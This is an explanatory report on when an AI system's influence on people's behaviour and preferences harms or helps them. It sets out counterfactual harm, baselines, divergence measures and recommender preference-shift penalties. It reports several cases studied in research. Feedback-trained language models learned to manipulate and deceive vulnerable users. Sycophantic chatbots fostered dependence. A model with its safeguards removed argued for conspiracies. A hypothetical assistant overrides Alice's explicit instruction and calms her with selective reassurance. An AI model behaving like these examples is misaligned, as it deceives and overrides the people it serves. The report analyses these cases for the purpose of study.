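# When an AI-induced change in human behaviour is a harm and when it is help

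## What the question asks, and the four criteria in brief

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems change what people do. A video feed keeps someone up an hour later than they had planned, a chatbot persuades a user to apply for a job, and an exercise app gets an office worker to take a daily walk. Companies intend some of these effects but not others. The effects can also involve important decisions. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), roughly 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, came from people who wanted advice on what to do next in their own lives. The question is when such a change harms the person and when it helps. Philosophers and welfare economists (economists who study how well off people are) have developed most of the concepts, and the evidence comes from experiments on people using AI systems.

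A change in someone's behaviour is not enough to show whether they were helped or harmed. Teaching and therapy change behaviour, and so do advertising and addiction. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, hold that influence on people's preferences is neither bad nor avoidable, since any design makes some actions easier than others. They add that moral education and public health shape preferences deliberately, as when a campaign against smoking treats the wish for a cigarette as a product of addiction or misinformation and tries to weaken it.

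Influence is inevitable, but this excuses less than it may seem to. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a man rides a subway car so crowded that he cannot help bumping into people, and he takes the opportunity to shove a rival for a job out of the door. He is responsible for the shove because he chose it, even though some bumping was unavoidable.

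The size of a change also doesn't show whether it is good. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people and a model with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size was not statistically significant. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the chatbot moved one group towards error about as far as it moved the other away from it. Participants also rated the chatbot's arguments more highly when it argued for the theory, so approval at the time is a poor guide as well.

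### What changes, and whether anyone meant it to

An AI system may change what a person does, wants, believes or is able to do. A man who uses a language app might practise every evening (behaviour), grow fond of the language (preference), find out which countries use it (belief) and learn to order dinner in it (skill). Any of these can happen without the others. In this report, a behaviour change is a difference in what a person does that an AI system brought about. A preference change is a difference in what the person wants or values, and it may never show in behaviour.

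The kinds of change affect one another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that practice builds skill, people tend to prefer activities they find easy, and doing something often comes before wanting to do it. They therefore describe preference change as an externality of behaviour change, meaning an effect the designer was not aiming for. If the new behaviour produces new wants, the designer has changed what people want as well as what they do. This weakens the common defence that behavioural design merely influences what people do and leaves all their options open.

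Beliefs deserve separate treatment because we can check them against facts. When Costello and colleagues told the misled participants what had happened and had a second chatbot rebut the false claims, belief in the theory dropped by 19.2 points and ended up below where it had started. A debriefing can't remove a new taste for fast food in the same way. Belief can also change without a matching change in behaviour. In the same experiments, the chatbot that argued for conspiracies had little effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the one that argued against conspiracies had a large effect.

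Whether anyone intended an AI's influence matters for blame, but much less for whether the person ends up worse off. The maker of an exercise app intends its users to exercise more. Other influence is a by-product of how developers train a system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error guided by a score, which in this case came from the feedback of simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. The study cannot show how often this happens to real people, but it shows that a training goal can produce manipulation that no one intended. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) treats influence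 with no identifiable human intention behind it as a separate ethical problem.

### Harm, benefit, welfare and baseline

"Worse off" refers to welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for that person. Welfare is different from moral worth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is an open question. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods such as friendship.

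The counterfactual account defines harm and benefit by comparison. On the standard formulation in Carlson (2018), an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened, and it benefits her overall if and only if she would have been worse off. The words "overall" and "on balance" allow for mixed effects. For example, a vaccination that makes someone's arm sore for a day still benefits them overall if it spares them a serious illness. Accounts of this type are dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a new paper arguing against them.

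Any such comparison needs a baseline, meaning a situation to compare the actual outcome with. The baseline might be no AI at all, the previous version of the product, or a human adviser, and the choice can greatly affect the conclusion. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of the advised participants reported that they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no different from the control group's. Because the control group also talked to the chatbot, the trial doesn't show how getting its advice compares with talking to a friend or to nobody.

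### Alice and the four criteria

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces a formal model of preferences that change over time with an invented case that is useful for comparing the criteria. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order her some fast food.

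Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it disregards her original request and supports her usual unhealthy diet, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. She now endorses what the assistant did, though she might have found it horrifying at the beginning.

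Like Alice, real users can be pleased with an influence they might not have chosen. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports on an experiment in which more than 2,400 people discussed personal conflicts with chatbots, some of them sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and some not. People who talked to the sycophantic ones became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted those chatbots more and were more likely to return to them. The research paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers a possible mechanism: the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often.

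There are four criteria for judging a change like Alice's:

- Divergence is the distance between how a person develops with the AI system and how they would have developed under the baseline. The greater the distance, the more reason there is for concern.
- Endorsement on reflection is the approval a person would give after thinking carefully with good information. A change that would win this approval is acceptable, and one that would not is suspect, however content the person feels now.
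- Autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgment and values. A change is acceptable on this criterion if it came about through the person's judgment, and objectionable if the system bypassed or exploited that judgment, even when the result is good.
- Welfare is how well the person's life goes for them. The change helps if their life goes better than it would have under the baseline, and harms if it goes worse.

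The verdicts on Alice depend on facts that the story leaves open. Suppose that without the assistant she would have gone on eating fast food and worrying about it, and that the assistant calmed her with selective reassurance. The divergence from what would have happened without the assistant is small, because she eats the same food either way. Her welfare is slightly higher, since she has stopped worrying. She fares worse on autonomy, because the assistant set aside an explicit instruction and eased her worries without giving her a fair picture of her health. Endorsement is harder to judge. She approves now, but she does not know how the assistant calmed her, and she might well withdraw her approval if she did.

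Suppose instead that the worry, left alone, would have led Alice to change her diet within the year. The divergence is now large and the assistant has made her life go worse, although it behaved in exactly the same way and she is just as content. The objection from autonomy still applies. Refusing to order the fast food would also be a problem, as Carroll and colleagues note, because the assistant would be overriding the choice of the Alice who is actually asking.

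### Harmed, wronged, or grounds for a ban

Three questions about an AI system can have different answers, though people often confuse them: whether it harmed someone, whether anyone wronged that person, and whether someone should change or ban the system. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. A stranger lets himself into your home while you are out, naps in your bed wearing clean pyjamas and a hairnet, damages nothing, and leaves no trace. You are no worse off, yet he has clearly wronged you. Healey suggests that people have legitimate expectations of one another, which rest on interests such as privacy and autonomy, and that breaking such an expectation wrongs a person whether or not it sets back any interest on that occasion.

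A person can also be left worse off without being wronged. A doctor who respects a competent patient's refusal of surgery does him no wrong, though the operation may have left him better off. Manipulation, like the nap, can wrong someone without harming him. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation observes that it sometimes benefits its target, and that few philosophers think it wrong only when it does harm.

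In the first version of Alice's story, then, she may have been lucky in the outcome and still have a complaint, because she gave an instruction and could reasonably expect the assistant to follow it. Her complaint is probably against the company that trained the assistant to maximise her satisfaction, as it is doubtful that present software can wrong anybody. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, similarly distinguishes being in a harmed state from one person's bringing that state about. One can establish that a user is in a harmed state before working out who, if anyone, caused it.

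Welfare bears most directly on whether a change harms a person, and autonomy on whether it wrongs them. Endorsement is relevant to both, since a person might reject a change because of where it left them or because of how it happened. Divergence by itself answers neither question, because it measures only how far behaviour moved, and someone still has to judge whether the change was for the better.

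Whether to change or ban a system is a separate question, because the decision affects everyone who uses it. Shaw and Tanyi discuss the liberal principle that harm to others gives a moral reason for legal or social coercion, though one that other considerations can outweigh. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that efforts to reduce manipulation could also make AI systems less useful. There are also many options between a ban and doing nothing. When Costello and colleagues instructed their chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it became about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but remained roughly as good at arguing people out of them.

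Legislators can also make a ban depend on more than one of these answers. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act, as Franklin and colleagues quote it, prohibited subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The ban would not have covered subliminal influence that caused no such harm, even if it seriously wronged the person.

### Four test cases

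The criteria need testing on real products, and four kinds of influence cover a reasonable range. Nudges change how options are presented without removing any or much altering their cost, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthier dishes at eye level. Habit apps and AI health coaches rely on repetition. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of one, Flourish, which its makers built around a loop in which check-ins with a chatbot lead into short well-being exercises. Tutoring systems work through instruction and have a large audience, since about 10% of all messages to ChatGPT ask for tutoring or teaching, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Recommender feeds use a person's past clicks to predict what they will click next, and rank that at the top.

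## Harm as being worse off than otherwise

On the counterfactual account, an event harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Applying this to a product with millions of users requires a version that handles probabilities, because nobody knows exactly what each user would have done instead. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) proposed the first formal definition of this kind in *Counterfactual harm*.

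### The formula

Their version compares what a system did with a default action, which the analyst chooses. It might be no treatment, a placebo or standard care. When there is a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken and d is the default action. The context, x, covers facts that the action doesn't affect, such as the person's age or medical history. The actual outcome is y, and y′ is an outcome that might have followed from the default. P(y′ | a, x, y) is the probability that y′ would have followed from the default, given what did happen. U is utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the person's own preferences, however one measures it. The term max{0, …} equals the shortfall in utility if there is one and zero otherwise, and Σ sums over every possible y′. Harm is therefore the expected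 amount by which the person falls short of what they would otherwise have had.

Benefit, b, has the same formula with the two utilities swapped, so it counts gains and ignores shortfalls. To judge an action in advance, one averages h and b over the outcomes it might produce. Richens and colleagues prove that the two averages are related in a simple way:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of a − expected utility of d

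The probabilities come from a causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and random noise. The analyst works out what noise could have produced the actual events, then reruns the equations with the default action in place of the real one.

An example from the same paper shows why it is worth separating harm from benefit. Half the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A strong drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so 80% also survive. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment, harm is the probability that a patient dies on the drug but would have lived without it. For the mild drug this is zero. For the strong drug it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half the patients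 would have recovered untreated and a fifth of those are allergic. The strong drug also saves more of the patients who would have died untreated, so its benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, against 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for the mild drug. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both drugs, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%.

### What an average can hide

The same arithmetic applies to tutoring. Suppose 50 of 100 pupils would pass an exam without extra help, and two AI tutoring programs would each raise that number to 80. The first program gives hints, which help 30 pupils pass who would otherwise have failed and leave the other results unchanged. The second gives answers, which help 40 pupils pass who would otherwise have failed, but 10 who would have passed come to rely on the answers, stop practising and fail. A trial that compared pass rates would find a gain of 30 percentage points for both programs.

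Researchers can't count the 10 pupils directly, because each pupil sits the exam either with the program or without it. With either program 20 pupils fail, and judging by the pass rates alone, all 20 might have failed anyway or all 20 might have passed without it. If a test beforehand identified the 50 pupils who would pass without a program, the trial would show their pass rate falling from 100% to 80% with the answers program. This is a good reason to report results for strong and weak pupils separately, although the average for a smaller group can also hide pupils who were made worse off.

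Whether 10 extra failures matter more than 10 extra passes is a moral question. Richens and colleagues represent the answer with a number, λ, and subtract λ times the harm from the utility of each outcome. Setting λ at zero treats harm and benefit alike, and a higher λ puts more weight on avoiding harm. Avoiding harm may sometimes mean giving up little benefit. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on trial data, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the effect of treatment by only 2%.

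Richens and colleagues prove that a system can't be relied on to avoid harm if it learns only from ratings or results, without a model of what would have happened otherwise. Under mild assumptions, any objective calculated from actual outcomes alone can lead the system, after some change in circumstances, to choose a more harmful action that is no better on average. This holds even if developers retrain the system in the new circumstances. The theorem doesn't show how common such changes are, but user feedback is an objective of this type, so a good record in testing is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

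### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a landlord refuses to return a tenant's £1,000 deposit. The tenant asks a chatbot what to do, follows its advice and recovers £500. Money stands in for utility here.

| Baseline | What she would have recovered | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No help | £0 | Benefit of £500 |
| A search engine | £300 | Benefit of £200 |
| A housing lawyer, after the fee | £700 | Harm of £200 |
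| A better chatbot that first asks to see her contract | £800 | Harm of £300 |

The chatbot gives the same advice in every row. On a literal reading of the counterfactual account, the only right row is the one that matches what the tenant would really have done otherwise. If she couldn't have afforded a lawyer, the comparison with a lawyer is irrelevant to whether the chatbot harmed her. But this reading becomes awkward as more people turn to chatbots, because the likely alternative to one chatbot is then another, and a poor product will look harmless if its competitors are equally poor.

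Richens and colleagues don't think any single default suits every case. If clinical guidelines require a drug and a doctor gives nothing, they compare the patient's outcome with what would have happened with the drug. If a passer-by with no duty of care gives nothing, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without treatment, so the passer-by does no harm. These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on who had a duty to treat the patient. An analyst who chooses the default by asking what someone was owed can't then use the resulting harm to show that they were owed it.

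Some philosophers conclude there is no deeper fact about harm. Alastair Norcross holds that the appropriate comparison depends on the context of the conversation, so that fundamentally no act really harms anyone. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. Northcott, in *Harm and Causation*, also defines harm as a contrast between alternatives, but he thinks this unites the different senses of the word. Northcott's view seems more useful here. Once someone has named the baseline, whether the tenant ended up £200 worse off is an ordinary factual question. Leaving the baseline unstated causes trouble, because a company will prefer to compare its product with no help and a critic will prefer to compare it with an ideal product.

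In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Daniel Immerman proposes one baseline for every case. An agent harms a person if that person ends up worse off than if the agent had not acted on them at all. This would rule out comparing the chatbot with a better one, because the comparison is always with the company leaving the tenant alone. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that the view fails when an agent does several things at once. This is a serious problem for applying the view to software, which may inform, flatter and advertise to a user in the same minute.

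#### Worse off than before

Another option is to compare people with their own past. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version of this historical baseline on which an event must cause the harm. Unruh counts any loss of well-being over time as a harm. A historical baseline is attractive in practice because a company can measure users before and after, without guessing what would otherwise have happened.

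The historical baseline works badly for people who were changing anyway. Suppose a child's reading score rises by 5 points during a year with an AI tutor, when ordinary lessons would have raised it by 10. She is better off than before but worse off than she would have been, and her parents would surely care more about the missing 5 points. The baseline also misses harm to people who start out badly off and are kept there, since they lose nothing. To cover them, Unruh adds that ill-being, such as pain, is a harm whether or not the person was ever free of it. This doesn't cover the child, who is making progress and isn't suffering.

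### When something else would have done the same

A man spends two hours of his evening on a video feed. If he hadn't opened it, he would have spent the same two hours on a rival feed. He is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so on the counterfactual account the feed did not harm him. The rival feed didn't harm him either, because he never opened it. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. Ben Bradley illustrated it in 2012 with a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack seems harmful, but it barely shortened his life.

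Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends the counterfactual account by separating harm in some respect from harm overall. The heart attack is harmful in some respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived Batman of his future, but it isn't harmful overall, because he was about to die anyway. Hanna takes the idea of harm by a group from Neil Feit. That idea fits the case of the two feeds, because the man would not have lost his evening if neither had existed. A regulator could act on that finding, but it is less useful to the man if he wants to complain about the particular feed he watched.

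A company might also argue that it would otherwise have done something worse itself. Bradley borrowed a case from Norcross in which an enraged man, Bobby Knight, chokes a philosopher after using anger-management techniques to stop himself from dismembering him. The counterfactual account implies that the choking benefits the victim. Hanna therefore revises the account for free actions, asking how the victim would have fared if the agent hadn't done that type of thing at all. The agent's basic intention, which here is to hurt the victim, determines the type. By this test, a company that uses autoplay to keep people watching can't excuse itself on the grounds that it would otherwise have used something more compulsive. The revision doesn't change the verdict on the rival feed, because Hanna keeps the original account when the alternative is someone else's action.

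Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, deals with similar cases without relying on intentions, which are often hard to establish inside a company. In his example, Arya has a painful disease. A red drug would cure her, one blue drug would leave her with a life not worth living, and another blue drug would be worse still. She takes the less bad blue drug, and would otherwise have taken the worse one. On the counterfactual account, the drug she took benefits her. Thieme thinks this account goes wrong by comparing every act with whatever would have replaced it. He instead divides the available outcomes into those close enough to the best to be worth wanting and those more like the worst. An act harms her overall if it guarantees her an outcome in the worse group, as taking either blue drug does. Thieme accepts that the dividing line is vague, and so far his account covers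 only one agent's choices, so it doesn't apply to the two feeds.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, do have an answer for the feeds. They say that an event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's outcome is worse than a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the standard in that context.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

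Their definition of causation lets us hold other facts as they actually were, including the fact that the rival feed took none of the man's time. If we hold that fixed and remove the feed he watched, he has a free evening. So the feed he watched caused him to lose his evening, and it harmed him if the default is a free evening.

They add a stricter grade of harm, which requires that the alternative would not have been even worse. For example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, when doing nothing would have led to a more serious crash. The car harms Bob but doesn't strictly harm him. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him, and that he would then have avoided both the fence and the crash. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the harm is strict. As with the tenant's chatbot, the verdict depends largely on which alternatives are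 considered.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict on the feeds by counting the feed's effect on the man but not its effect on the rival. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom to choose which effects count lets analysts tailor their results. Richens and colleagues reply with a case in which an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had swum out, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the causal definition implies that the officer harmed him. That seems wrong, because the soldier was going to die whatever the officer did. Holding the background fixed is convincing for the feeds but not for the snipers, and neither group gives a general rule for telling such cases apart.

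### When an assistant fails to help

An AI assistant helps a man with a form but doesn't mention that he qualifies for a grant. He would have been better off if it had, so the counterfactual account seems to imply that the assistant harmed him. This is the problem of omission. In Bradley's version, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Most people would say that Batman failed to benefit Robin, which is different from harming him.

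Hanna accepts that Batman harmed Robin slightly. He argues that the Joker harmed Robin by preventing the gift, and that Batman's change of mind had the same effect. He denies that every failure to help is a harm, because his account applies to events and a mere failure to act may not be an event. de Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, finds this too lenient on thoughtless people. On Hanna's view, Batman does no harm if he walks past a drowning Robin because it never occurs to him to help, but if he considers a rescue and decides against it, that could count as a harmful event. Similarly, an assistant that never checked for grants would be judged more favourably than one that checked and kept quiet, though the man loses the same money either way.

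The formal accounts judge an omission by comparing it with a baseline. Richens and colleagues point out that if Robin had paid for the clubs and a shop clerk withheld them, the clerk would harm him, because the default is that he gets them. Beckers and colleagues say the same of tipping: leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in much of Europe. By this reasoning, the assistant harmed the man if he was paying for advice on grants, but not if he had only asked it to correct his spelling. Those answers seem right, but they bring harm close to wronging because they depend on what the man could legitimately expect. At least for omissions, it is hard to say whether an AI system harmed someone until we have decided what it was supposed to do for them.

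### Whether to give up on harm

Bradley thought these problems were serious enough that moral theory should drop the concept of harm, which he called a "Frankensteinian jumble" (quoted by Beckers and colleagues). A researcher could follow his advice by reporting how a product changed people's sleep, grades or income against a stated comparison, without using the word "harm". Legislators would find this harder. The proposal for the EU's AI Act uses "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, by Beckers and colleagues' count.

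Defenders of the counterfactual account tend to limit what it is meant to explain. Hanna says that it identifies harms, and that how much they matter is a question for other moral theories. Feit likewise gives harm a smaller role in ethics than philosophers usually do, but *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) judges this defence unsuccessful. The more modest position is enough for judging AI products, where the first question is usually whether people are worse off than they would otherwise have been.

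Adam Wingårdh's 2026 paper objects that in most ordinary cases of harm, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Peet and Pitcovski, 2022) had already made a similar argument from physics. It argues that if physical processes involve real chance, then on the standard theory of counterfactuals, the value of any event for a person is indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.

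Suppose a woman spends two hours on a feed. Without it she might have slept or quarrelled with her sister, and perhaps nothing about her or the world settles which, so it is hard to say whether the feed left her worse off. The formula from Richens and colleagues seems to help, because it works with probabilities. Say there was a 60% chance of sleep, which would have been 2 units better than the feed, and a 40% chance of a quarrel, which would have been 3 units worse. The expected harm is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the expected benefit is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so on average the feed made no difference.

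This is only a partial answer to Wingårdh. In the models that Richens and colleagues use, the outcome is certain once the noise is fixed, so the probabilities express ignorance about a definite fact. If Wingårdh is right, there may be no such fact about this woman, in which case the figure of 1.2 describes the risks she faced, not what the feed did to her. Evidence about groups is more secure. If a company randomly assigned a million people to use the feed or go without it, and those with the feed slept 20 minutes less on average, that difference would be real even if there were no definite fact about what the feed did to any one of them.

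## Divergence: how far AI moves a person from their expected course

The counterfactual account of harm requires judging how well off a person is under each alternative, and people may disagree about this when an AI system has changed what the person wants. Divergence avoids that disagreement because a large distance from the baseline can serve as a warning sign before anyone has decided what is good for the person.

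Comparing a person with how they started works no better here than it did for harm, because people change a great deal anyway. *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, compares the kinds of electronics and clothing that Amazon customers reviewed in two consecutive periods. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and at most 1 for mixes with nothing in common, was 0.795. Part of this is probably because someone who has just bought headphones seldom needs another pair. Still, a before-and-after comparison would flag most customers, whatever the recommender had done.

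### Predicting where a recommender will lead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a method a company could apply before releasing a new recommender. The paper represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and the item the user chooses as another list, xₜ. The item's value to the user, xₜ · uₜ, is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

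The first step is to learn how users' preferences change. Engineers train a neural network on records of what past recommenders offered and what users chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the network estimates them and predicts each user's next click by assuming that users are more likely to pick items they value more. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted clicks resemble the real ones. The method depends on that assumption being roughly right.

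The engineers then run the new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers a selection, the simulated user picks an item, both go into the history, and this repeats. Averaging many runs shows how preferences would probably change. Earlier recommenders may already have pushed existing users to extremes. For these users, a second version of the method infers the preferences they arrived with from their later choices, then simulates their history again with a different recommender.

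Next comes the comparison with "safe shifts", meaning kinds of development that the designers are prepared to trust. Carroll and colleagues suggest two. One is no change at all from the initial preferences, which they call very crude. The other is the natural shift: ideally, how preferences would develop if users could take in all the available content and choose freely from it. No such users exist, so a recommender that picks items at random stands in for having no recommender. The distance from a safe shift is:

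D = Σ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ stands for the preferences the user would have had at time t under the safe shift, E averages over possible outcomes, and Σ sums over time. D is how much more users value what they are watching than they would have if their preferences had developed under the safe shift. If a feed has led a man to love wrestling videos he would otherwise have found dull, D is large.

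Finally, the engineers train the recommender to maximise engagement minus a penalty for its distance from each safe shift. This amounts to scoring every chosen item by the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

### What the simulations found

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users so that they could check it against known preferences. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, usually near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving their tastes there.

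The comparison was between short-sighted recommenders, which maximised immediate engagement, and long-term ones, which used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the whole interaction. The table gives the value of the chosen items according to each set of preferences. Rounding explains small differences in the totals.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
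|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty drove users strongly towards one part of the circle. By then they valued its choices highly, but they would have disliked them if their preferences had developed naturally. With the penalty, the distance from the natural shift fell from 8.58 to 0.71, and engagement fell by about 30%. That is a large loss for a company that sells advertising, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. The penalised system's high total is weak evidence that users would be better off, because its developers trained it to maximise that total.

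A real company would have to rely on the learned model, since it can't look up anyone's true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommenders on the learned model, the penalised one still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36. But the model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's total as 7.17, more than twice the true figure, which made the worst recommender look safer than it was.

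They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation was advantageous, and that their simulation left out the beliefs about the world that real preferences depend on. Chatbots would be harder to study than feeds, whose records at least show what the user passed over. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well AI assistants keep up with users over months of conversation, starts from the problem that ordinary conversations don't reveal people's underlying preferences, so the time and cause of a change are unknown.

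### Influence as any difference from inaction

In the 2024 paper that introduced Alice, Carroll and colleagues defined influence more generally. They imagine an inaction policy, under which the AI system always does nothing. The person's preferences could then follow various paths, each with some probability. The system influences the person if it changes those probabilities at all:

P(path | AI system) ≠ P(path | inaction)

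A person's expected course includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences, so an assistant that correctly tells a commuter her train is late has influenced her. The definition sets no minimum size for a change and doesn't imply that the change is bad. It only identifies changes that someone might need to judge.

Two of the training objectives in the paper build on it. The natural-shifts objective scores the system's actions by the preferences the person would have had if the system had not acted. Changing people's preferences to make them easier to please therefore doesn't raise the score. But the objective can still reward harmful influence, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it and would be unhappy if he did. Left alone, he would keep the ambition, so an assistant trained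 on this objective would push him into poetry and keep him there even after he no longer wanted to be a poet.

Under the constrained objective, every path a person's preferences might take must stay exactly as likely as it would be if the system did nothing. Within that limit, the system may satisfy people's preferences at each moment as well as it can. This protects Derek, but it also rules out a tutor who gets a child to like maths. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it counted as optimal was to do nothing.

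### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) would permit some influence and limit its amount. Their "bounded influence" constraint compares a person's expected preferences with the AI system and under a baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap at time t is Δ(t), and there are two limits:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every t

B is a budget for the total over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran intend δₘₐₓ to limit how fast preferences change.

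Suppose we describe a girl's preferences by how likely she is to choose each of four activities on a free evening. Her baseline is her preferences without either of two products, an excellent AI maths tutor and a mildly harmful video feed. We can measure how far a product moves her simply by the share of her preferences that changes, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between her baseline probabilities and her probabilities with the product.

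| | Maths puzzles | Reading | Seeing friends | Short videos | Distance from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0 |
| With the tutor | 35% | 25% | 30% | 10% | 0.30 |
| With the feed | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 0.10 |

For the tutor, the differences are 25, 5, 0 and 30 points. Half their sum is 30 points, or 0.30. That is three times the feed's score, even though the tutor has given her a love of maths and the feed has taken away some of her reading and time with friends. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the scores are about 0.125 for the tutor and 0.008 for the feed, so the tutor looks about fifteen times as worrying. A budget therefore means little until someone has chosen the measure.

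Adding up divergence over time also penalises changes that last, although most people want the effects of education to last. If the tutor's effect grows by 0.05 a month for six months and then stays at 0.30, while the feed has an effect of 0.10 from the first month onward, the monthly gaps over a year add up to 2.85 for the tutor and 1.20 for the feed. A budget of 2 would stop the tutor and allow the feed.

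The formula also fails to limit speed as intended, because it caps the size of the gap rather than how fast it grows. If δₘₐₓ is 0.15, the feed passes although it produced its entire gap in one month, and the tutor fails in the fourth month although it never moved her by more than 0.05 in any month. Capping the gap's growth at 0.06 a month would reverse both results. That would be an improvement here, but fast changes can also be good, as when someone drops a false belief in an afternoon.

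The formula also averages over possible futures before measuring the distance. If a feed were equally likely to push a moderate voter left or right, the average would stay in the centre and the distance would be zero. The 2024 definition would count this as influence, because it compares all the probabilities.

### Direction and gravity

An app that persuaded the same girl to give up her friends entirely and watch videos instead would score 0.30, the same as the tutor. No other distance measure would solve this, because a distance shows only how far her behaviour moved, not in which direction.

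Experiments on real people can also show that AI changed someone without showing whether the change was for the better. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate from 1 to 9 how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Two weeks later, the average rating had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 where the chatbot argued for leniency and risen from 3.2 to 4.7 where it argued for strictness. Ratings didn't change significantly after neutral conversations. The sample was small and young, but the comparison is good evidence that the chatbot changed people's judgments. It doesn't show whether those judgments got better or worse, and they may well have improved on some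 acts and worsened on others.

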